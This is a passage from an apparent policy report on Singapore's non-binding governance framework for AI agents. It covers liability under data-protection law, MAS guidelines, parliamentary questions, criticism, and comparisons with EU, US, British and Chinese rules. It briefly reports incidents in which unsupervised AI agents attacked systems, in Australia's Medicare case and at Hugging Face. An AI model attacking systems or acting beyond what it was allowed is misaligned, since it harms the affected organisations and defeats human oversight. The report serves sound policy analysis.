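| Data protection | The shop's precautions were not reasonable | A fine or an order from PDPC; a claim by a customer who suffered a loss | Yes, as evidence of reasonable precautions |
| Contract | The shop promised customers confidentiality, or a vendor promised the shop a secure agent | Compensation | Not if the shop made an absolute promise; clear terms with the vendor, which IMDA recommended in January, could help the shop recover its costs |
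| Negligence | The shop owed customers a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, causing a loss | Compensation | Possibly, but a court can set a higher or lower standard than IMDA |
| Sector rules | The deployer is, for example, a bank or a hospital | Action by the sector's regulator | Only where IMDA's advice overlaps with the regulator's rules |

Public agencies are an exception, because the Personal Data Protection Act does not cover them. They have separate data rules.

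A data leak at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore company known for barbecued pork, shows what PDPC looks for. In April 2026, an employee asked an AI tool to write a program for sending marketing emails. The prompt did not mention hiding recipients' addresses from each other. The program sent the emails in batches of 1,000, and each customer could see the other addresses in the batch. It exposed more than 95,000 addresses, as Chee (2026) reported in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*. The employee had tested the program by checking its activity logs but had not opened a test email.

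PDPC blamed human error, not a malfunction of the AI tool. It found that the company had not tested the code enough, had relied on one employee without a supervisor's review, and had no policy on using generative AI at work. IMDA's January text recommends similar measures for agents, including testing before release, human approval before sending communications, and staff training. If the company had followed that advice, it would have addressed each of PDPC's criticisms, and someone might have noticed the attachment.

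However, neither the Act nor the framework shields a deployer from liability for following the guidance. When PDPC sets a fine, the Act lets it consider whether the organisation had adequate measures in place despite the breach. The guidance could also count against a deployer. If the shop let its agent email 3,000 people without approval, a customer's lawyer could point out that the government had advised against it. PDPC would know the advice well, since IMDA acts as the commission. But Bee Cheng Hiang's was the first AI-related breach reported to PDPC, and it involved code written with AI rather than an agent, so it is unclear how much weight the framework would carry.

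On 2 September, PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking from Bee Cheng Hiang instead of fining it. The company promised an independent technical review of AI-generated code that involves personal data, and an automatic block on mass emails that show several addresses. A company chooses whether to give an undertaking, but PDPC can then enforce it. In another case, PDPC wrote that it would verify the company's compliance and could issue a direction if the company broke its promises, according to *Voluntary Undertaking by Asia Properties & Assets Consultancy Pte Ltd*.

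Other companies have paid fines for breaches of similar size. In November, the law firm Rajah & Tann was fined S$247,000 after someone stole the personal data of more than 100,000 people, including bank account and insurance details. The Star's *Top Singapore law firm fined S$247,000 for data breach* (2026) reported that cybersecurity staff had dismissed warnings. The more sensitive data and the ignored warnings probably explain much of the difference. The shop's delivery list falls between the two, because home addresses are more sensitive than email addresses but less useful to a thief than bank details.

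If the shop bought its agent, PDPC would also have to consider the vendor's role. On 20 July, PDPC published guidelines on how the Act applies to generative AI, as the law firm Rahmat Lim explains in *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026). The June draft divided data-protection duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, according to DSCI, an Indian industry body. The guidelines are also advisory, but PDPC can enforce the Act they interpret.

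### The financial regulator's guidelines

If the deployer is a bank, it also has to satisfy the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects financial institutions to assign clear accountability for overseeing AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control risks from other companies' AI, and match their effort to the level of risk.

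MAS's guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence. But MAS supervises banks continuously and can take poor compliance into account when it assesses an institution's risk. A bank therefore has more reason to follow MAS's guidelines than an online shop has to follow IMDA's advice.

| | Agentic framework | MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow it | Any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore | All financial institutions |
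| Systems covered | Agents built on language models | All forms of AI |
| Who checks | No one routinely | MAS, as part of its supervision |
| If the organisation ignores it | No penalty | No direct penalty, but possibly a worse risk assessment |
| Start date | 22 January 2026 | In two stages, on 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| Advice specific to agents | Most of the text | MAS will consult in 2027 on what more the sector needs |

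CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop or operate. If a vendor's agent sent one bank client's statement to another, the bank could not simply blame the vendor. MAS could ask which executive was responsible, how the bank had rated the agent's risk, and what it had checked before buying the agent.

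The bank has until October 2027 to set up oversight and a risk management system, and until October 2028 to meet the expectations on life-cycle controls and capabilities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The life-cycle controls matter most for an agent. In the November 2025 draft, they included human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS had originally proposed a 12-month transition for all the guidelines' expectations.

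MAS plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what additional guidance on agents would be useful, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. It has not committed to binding rules. Banks will already have general duties for all AI when MAS decides what to add for agents.

### What MPs asked and how ministers answered

Members of parliament from the governing People's Action Party and the opposition Workers' Party have asked whether Singapore will regulate agents. In October 2025, Andre Low asked what the government's specific plan was and whether it would include legislation. MDDI replied that many of the risks were "extensions of existing challenges", and that it was reviewing how to strengthen existing frameworks.

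In February 2026, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would make the agentic framework enforceable. MDDI named no specific trigger, but said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

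In July, Alex Yeo asked more specifically which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulation, and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about employment. MDDI (2026) named three considerations: how the technology is deployed, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It set no threshold and did not say whether the government would require human oversight. It did explain how guidance might lead to regulation, saying that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give agencies feedback for later policy.

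In August, Cai asked what standard of care applied to organisations whose agents act without human review. A negligence claim by the customers in the shop example would depend on that standard. MDDI (2026) pointed to the agentic framework and said controls should be proportionate to an agent's risks and autonomy. This advice is sensible but doesn't specify the minimum precautions a court would require.

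The Medicare incident in Australia prompted at least three MPs to file questions for the October sitting. In a written answer on 6 October, Teo said that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. That statement covers only reported attacks, and Australia's government did not know about the intrusion into its own system until OpenAI told it. Teo also said that Singapore's government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

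The next day, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing rules on risk management, oversight and incident reporting apply to agents. He added that sector regulators were working with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not" (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). He described the government's review in almost the same words as the answer to Low a year earlier. IMDA had published and revised the agentic framework in the meantime, but the review had not produced any binding requirement for agents in general.

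Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. Tan Kiat How did not name such a duty. He said Singapore welcomed companies that took responsibility, but "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us", according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). He also said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules. The duty to report personal data breaches might not cover a case like Australia's, where neither side has found evidence that the agent reached personal records. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act requires owners of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents, but that duty falls on the victim, which may learn of the incident after others do.

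A week later, on 14 October, the government announced its taskforce for telecommunications, media and related industries. The taskforce's guidelines will help potential victims defend themselves but will not require developers to warn them. MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore had formed a similar group for the financial sector in July.

On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling proposed her registry of agents in an adjournment motion, a procedure in which an MP speaks and a minister replies, without a vote. She wanted national infrastructure that would work across companies' "walled gardens". Jasmin Lau agreed that people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. She did not commit to a registry, but said the government would assess whether one "may eventually be needed", AsiaOne reported. She also said that Singapore would promote common testing tools for agents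 when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, in 2027.

A registry would help the shop's customers if they did not know whose agent had emailed them, but it would not establish that the operator had been careless or require the operator to pay them.

As of early December, the government had not made any part of the agentic framework compulsory. The most concrete later step came from MAS, which will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanges between customers' agents and financial institutions, as Goh (2026) reported in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. In November, MAS chief executive Chia Der Jiun warned consumers not to give agents their financial login details because safeguards were still too weak.

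### Binding rules or guidance

Most of the MPs asked about binding rules rather than arguing for them. Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, was more direct about the need for limits, saying on 17 November that banks and wealth managers must curb agents' autonomy over clients' money. He asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, said guardrails in finance must be proportionate to the risk. Tan (2026) reported both views in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*. The two views are compatible, since a rule could cover agents that move clients' money and exempt those that summarise research.

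Teo has also moved towards regulation, at least in her remarks on AI generally. In September she raised the idea of AI safety regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), and compared the safeguards AI needs with those in aviation, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). The comparison is demanding because airlines must follow safety rules and report serious incidents, whereas deployers of agents can decline IMDA's advice.

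The government argues for guidance on the grounds that the technology and the ways of testing it are still changing, and that existing laws cover many of the harms. IMDA's revision of the framework within four months of its launch supports the first point. MAS's guidelines will take almost three years to go from draft to full effect, but partly because MAS gave institutions time to prepare. Legislation can also be fast when its subject is narrow. In 2024, Parliament took about five weeks to pass a ban on digitally manipulated election advertising that misrepresents candidates. A similarly narrow law could require deployers to keep logs of high-risk actions and leave IMDA to update the technical details.

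It is harder to tell how many organisations follow the guidance. The companies that commented on the framework or contributed case studies are the most likely to take an interest. Bee Cheng Hiang had no policy on generative AI three months after the framework's launch and seven years after Singapore's first AI framework. A legal duty might have attracted its attention, although the company already had a legal duty to protect its customers' data and still no one opened a test email.

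Small firms may need simpler products as much as stricter rules. In *Singapore’s first AI-related data breach underscores the catch-22 SMEs are in*, Lam (2026) asks whether it is realistic to expect non-specialists to understand AI's technical risks. If the email program had not allowed more than one customer's address to be shown, the employee would not have needed to understand the code. A rule for vendors could therefore protect more customers than the same rule for every shop that uses their products.

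Businesses might welcome binding rules that told them exactly what to do. The online shop now has to decide for itself how large a refund its agent may pay without approval, and it may learn only after an accident whether PDPC or a court considers its precautions reasonable. A binding rule would remove this uncertainty only if its terms were clear. If Parliament banned irreversible actions without human review, the shop might need a clerk to approve every refund. If the law instead required "appropriate" review, the shop would be no more certain than it is now. A fixed limit would be clearer, but one that suits a kettle shop would be too low for a bank.

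Victims have the most to gain from binding rules. PDPC's fines do not go to the people whose data leaked, and would be small if shared among them. The fine on Rajah & Tann works out at less than S$2.50 for each person affected. A customer can sue under the Personal Data Protection Act but has to prove a loss, and few people would go to court over a leaked address. In 2022, the Court of Appeal held that emotional distress can count as a loss, but that losing control of personal data is not enough by itself.

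The customer would also need evidence of what the agent did, which the deployer holds. A shop faces no penalty for ignoring IMDA's January advice to log its agent's actions, but without logs its customers may be unable to show why their data leaked. A duty to keep these logs and disclose them to people with a claim would help victims without prescribing how deployers design their agents. It would not help with small losses, where making a claim costs more than the compensation. The no-fault insurance that the AI Verify Foundation suggested in 2024 would be more useful for those losses, but it is still only a proposal.

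## Reception by industry and other governments

Technology companies and law firms welcomed the agentic framework, but the companies quoted at the launch all sell agents or AI testing. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* quoted executives from three of them:

| Company | What it sells | What its executive said |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services, including tools for building agents | Agents need visibility, containment and alignment built into infrastructure, along with human judgement |
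| Google Cloud | Cloud services, including tools for building agents | Building trust is a shared responsibility, and Google's open protocols help to secure agents |
| Resaro | Independent tests of AI systems, according to SmartCitiesWorld | The framework fills a gap in policy guidance and helps organisations define limits and identify risks |

Only Resaro's co-chief executive, April Chin, assessed the framework itself. The other two mostly described what agents need or what their own company offers. Chin may well be right about the gap, but Resaro, which IMDA accredited as a tester in October, stands to benefit from a framework that recommends testing.

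In version 1.5, IMDA thanks dozens of companies and several professional bodies, but no trade unions or consumer associations, which represent people affected by agents. Roughly 30 of the about 50 documents on the framework's reading list come from technology companies and consultancies.

Law firms mostly summarised the framework for clients. They agreed that it was not binding, although Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) referred to measures that organisations "must implement", which could confuse readers. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advised companies to prepare for regulatory scrutiny.

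Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026) argued that American companies had reason to pay attention to the framework because regulators, state attorneys general or customers might take action over poor controls. Some AI laws also protect companies that follow recognised good practice. Singapore's law offers no such protection, and an American company would have to check whether the AI law that applies to it recognises IMDA's framework.

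### Criticism and possible replies

The most detailed practical criticism comes from a company blog, Code Partners' *When AI Starts Acting*. It praises the framework's attention to action-space, agent identity and the skills of junior staff. It calls the framework "an excellent guide for your first few agents" but a "dangerous map" for the thousandth.

Code Partners argues that human approval does not scale. IMDA concedes this and recommends approval only at significant checkpoints. But Code Partners also expects companies to come under pressure to remove people altogether, and voluntary guidance can do little to stop them.

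Code Partners' second concern is how agents from different organisations interact, such as a purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier's sales agent. IMDA acknowledged in May that outcomes are harder to test when agents cross organisational boundaries. A company can cap what its own agent may pay but can't inspect the supplier's agent, so the concern remains largely valid.

The third criticism is that the framework treats the security of protocols such as MCP too lightly. Code Partners wants systems to verify every action, not only the agent's first login. IMDA's May additions on agent identity and MCP connections partly address this. Terminal 3's payroll system is close to what Code Partners asks for, but IMDA presents it as an example rather than a minimum standard.

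*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), an academic paper, objects that Singapore's framework, the EU's AI Act and similar documents all assume that good design can make meaningful human accountability possible. The paper presents an impossibility theorem about assigning accountability in groups of people and AI agents.

Whether this undermines the framework depends on what accountability means. The online shop's agent and the courier's agent might exchange 200 messages and agree on far too much compensation. The companies can decide in advance which of them bears such a loss, as IMDA has advised since January, but it may be impossible to identify an employee who could have foreseen and prevented it. It is therefore more reasonable for the framework to hold a company accountable for an agent than to expect a particular person to have been in control.

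*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises Singapore's 2020 framework, on which the agentic one builds. It argues that the 2020 framework treats autonomy as a system having "full control", and so overlooks the instructions and permissions that developers set. The agentic framework largely addresses this with its concept of action-space. The paper also objects to describing language models in human terms. That criticism still applies to the agentic framework, since IMDA calls the model the agent's "brain" in version 1.5.

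Other academics are more favourable. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts governance centred on the companies that develop models with governance centred on the organisations that control what agents do. It favours the second approach and places Singapore much closer to it. That approach suits a payment limit, which only the deployer can set, but is less suited to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which a developer was running the agents itself.

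### Whether the framework was the first

In the launch statement, MDDI called the framework the "first in the world to include a comprehensive guide" for enterprises deploying agents. Baker McKenzie (2026) and the academic paper *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) made the broader claim that it was the first governance framework designed specifically for agents, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* described it as the first published globally. Withers more cautiously called it "one of the first" comprehensive policy responses.

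Several organisations had already published on the subject:

| Date | Issuer | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | World Economic Forum and Capgemini | A white paper on the benefits and risks of agents |
| 2025 | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Agents as an emerging concern in a general report on AI governance |
| 22 October 2025 | CSA, Singapore's cybersecurity agency | A draft guide to securing agents |
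| 27 November 2025 | World Economic Forum and Capgemini | A guide to classifying, evaluating and governing agents |
| 22 January 2026 | IMDA | A guide for organisations that deploy agents |

Two earlier reports on AI agents offered different kinds of guidance. The first, described in The Innovator's *New Report Weighs The Benefits And Risks Of AI Agents* (2025), weighs benefits against risks. The second, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), names concerns such as traceability and coordination between agents. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, CSA also released a discussion paper on securing agents a few months before IMDA launched the framework.

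In a November 2025 white paper, the World Economic Forum recommended least privilege, a unique identifier for each agent, logs of every action, sandbox testing and an assigned form of human oversight. IMDA included all five in its January 2026 framework and cites the paper as a source.

The Forum went further than IMDA on some points. In its risk assessment, an organisation first sets a threshold for acceptable risk, although the Forum concedes that defining clear thresholds remains a central challenge. IMDA asks only whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The Forum also recommended procedures for people to take over critical work when an agent fails, which IMDA covered in more detail only in May.

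IMDA's January text is more specific than the Forum's about daily operations, such as which actions need approval and what each team is responsible for. Davis Wright Tremaine likewise found the Forum's discussion of risk and governance generally less detailed.

IMDA's framework was not the first for governing AI agents, because the World Economic Forum had published one two months earlier. It is reasonable, though, to call it the first comprehensive guide from a government. The closest government documents were also Singaporean. The Cyber Security Agency's draft covered only security, and GovTech's framework, which IMDA drew on, matched agents' risks with technical controls.

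In a more specific follow-up in May 2026, the World Economic Forum proposed an authorisation profile for agents that combines rules on delegation, system design and oversight in one document.

### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union regulates agents through its AI Act, which does not mention them as a separate category. In November 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). The European Commission now says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient to cover agents, though it still describes its regulatory considerations as preliminary.

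Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required chatbots and other interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) explains that the Commission's guidance names agents as an example and requires the notice at the start of the first interaction. If Muse had sold Matt Robb's keyboard in Paris instead of Toronto, this rule would probably have covered its messages to the buyer. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) lists the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. IMDA recommends a similar notice, but its framework sets no penalty for deployers who leave it out.

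The EU AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine. People must be able to oversee these systems and override their output. An agent that ranks job applicants, like X0PA's, would generally count as high-risk. The online shop's refund agent probably would not, so the Act would not require a clerk to approve large refunds. IMDA recommends human checkpoints for both agents but cannot enforce them.

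The Act also covers model developers, which IMDA's framework mostly does not. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk. Developers of models classified this way must assess and manage the models' risks, including those from their use in agents.

### Guidance in the United States, Britain and China

The United States has concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to help agents work securely and exchange information across different systems. The initiative relies on industry-led standards and open protocols, and one of its stated aims is to cement American dominance in the technology. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST has also released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation,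 and planned sessions to hear from the finance, healthcare and education sectors. IMDA's guidance covers how organisations such as banks should use their existing identity systems, while NIST is working on how those systems should develop.

Britain's main guidance on agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released on 1 May 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, it recommends limited privileges, strong identity management, trusted registries, human approval for higher-risk actions and phased deployment. It is not binding, but Hogan Lovells thinks it could become an early security baseline.

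China's cyberspace regulator and two other government bodies issued opinions on agents on 8 May. The opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent makes with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent makes autonomously. When an agent decides autonomously, users should have the right to know about the decision and keep ultimate control.

Hogan Lovells notes that the Chinese opinions, like Singapore's framework, are not legally binding. However, the opinions propose strong regulation of agents in high-risk sectors and self-regulation elsewhere, while IMDA gives the same general advice to every sector.

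The table compares the main texts:

| | Singapore | European Union | United States | Britain and partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main text** | Agentic framework | AI Act | NIST's standards programme | Joint security guidance | Opinions on agents |
| **Binding?** | No | Yes, in stages | No | No | No |
| **Addressed to** | Deployers | Providers of AI systems and models, and deployers | Industry and standards developers | Organisations adopting agents | Those who develop, deploy or use agents |
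| **Identity** | A unique, verifiable identity for each agent | Notice to people that they are dealing with AI; no general rule on separate agent identities | Concept paper on identity and authorisation | Strong identity management and trusted registries | Access control |
| **Human approval** | Before high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions | Human oversight of high-risk systems | No requirement | Before higher-risk actions | Users keep ultimate control over autonomous decisions |
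| **Testing** | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Required for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk | No requirement | Simulated attacks and continuous monitoring | Safety measures throughout the life cycle |

A company that follows IMDA's advice would have made a start on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because both involve testing and human oversight. But it could not assume that it complied with the Act, since those requirements are legally enforceable and IMDA lets each deployer decide how much testing is enough.

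### Influence abroad

There is little public evidence that another government has adopted the agentic framework or based a rule on it. The joint guidance and the Chinese opinions came out after January and resemble the framework in places, but that does not show that either was based on it. Least privilege and logging are long-established security practices, and the Forum had recommended both for agents in November 2025.

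The framework appears in international research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses IMDA's four approval triggers alongside the EU's oversight rule and a Chinese report on safety standards for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, uses the framework to represent Singapore's position on human accountability. Both citations show that researchers consider the framework worth comparing with binding law, but they are not evidence that anyone has applied it.

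The agentic AI framework is most likely to have influence in ASEAN, because Singapore leads the bloc's working group on AI governance. There is also a precedent, as ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics is organised around the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework. So far, however, Singapore's government has described its ASEAN work on agents mainly as a plan. MDDI's launch statement referred to building a trusted AI ecosystem but did not promise a regional guide to agents, and Jasmin Lau's proposal for common testing tools is for 2027.

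Joint testing, such as the data-leakage exercise with South Korea's AI safety institute, has produced more concrete results. But South Korea could share a testing method without accepting IMDA's advice on approvals or accountability.

IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 June. Malay Mail (2026) reported that it would cover research on AI safety and security, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access to advanced models. TechNode Global added that the research would include agents and methods for evaluating them. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) linked the agreement to concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

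The agreement could help Singapore test models it could not otherwise examine, which would address a weakness in guidance aimed at deployers. Microsoft does not commit to following the framework in its own products under any of the agreement's three areas.

Alignment with international standards is also at an early stage. In May, IMDA pointed deployers to industry work such as OAuth 2.1 and lists of agent threats from the security organisation OWASP. Its reading list includes nothing from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization. In November, the government said it was working with international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, AsiaOne reported.

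### Praise and adoption

Some foreign commentators have urged their own governments to learn from Singapore. In GovInsider's *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, a former minister of state in the Maldives called the framework a strategic blueprint for governments with few resources. An Australian blog post, *Singapore's agentic AI framework gives government a practical path forward* (2026), recommended version 1.5 to Australian public agencies the day after that version was released. Neither piece shows that the Maldives or Australia has adopted the framework.

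Favourable accounts can also overstate the evidence that the framework is being used. A case study published on the public-sector platform Apolitical, written with help from AI, says that Amazon Web Services, Google, DBS and Salesforce contributed "feedback and deployments". IMDA thanks all four, but only Google of the four is among the 14 outside contributors of case studies in version 1.5.

The 14 case studies are weak evidence of adoption, because they show that organisations can follow IMDA's advice but not that the advice changed what they did. At least three of the projects started before the framework existed: Google's trial with the government, GovTech's coding assistants and OCBC's drafting system.

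IMDA could learn more by asking contributors what they changed after reading the framework. A payment limit that a company added because of the January text would be evidence of influence, while a limit the company already had is evidence only that IMDA chose a workable recommendation.
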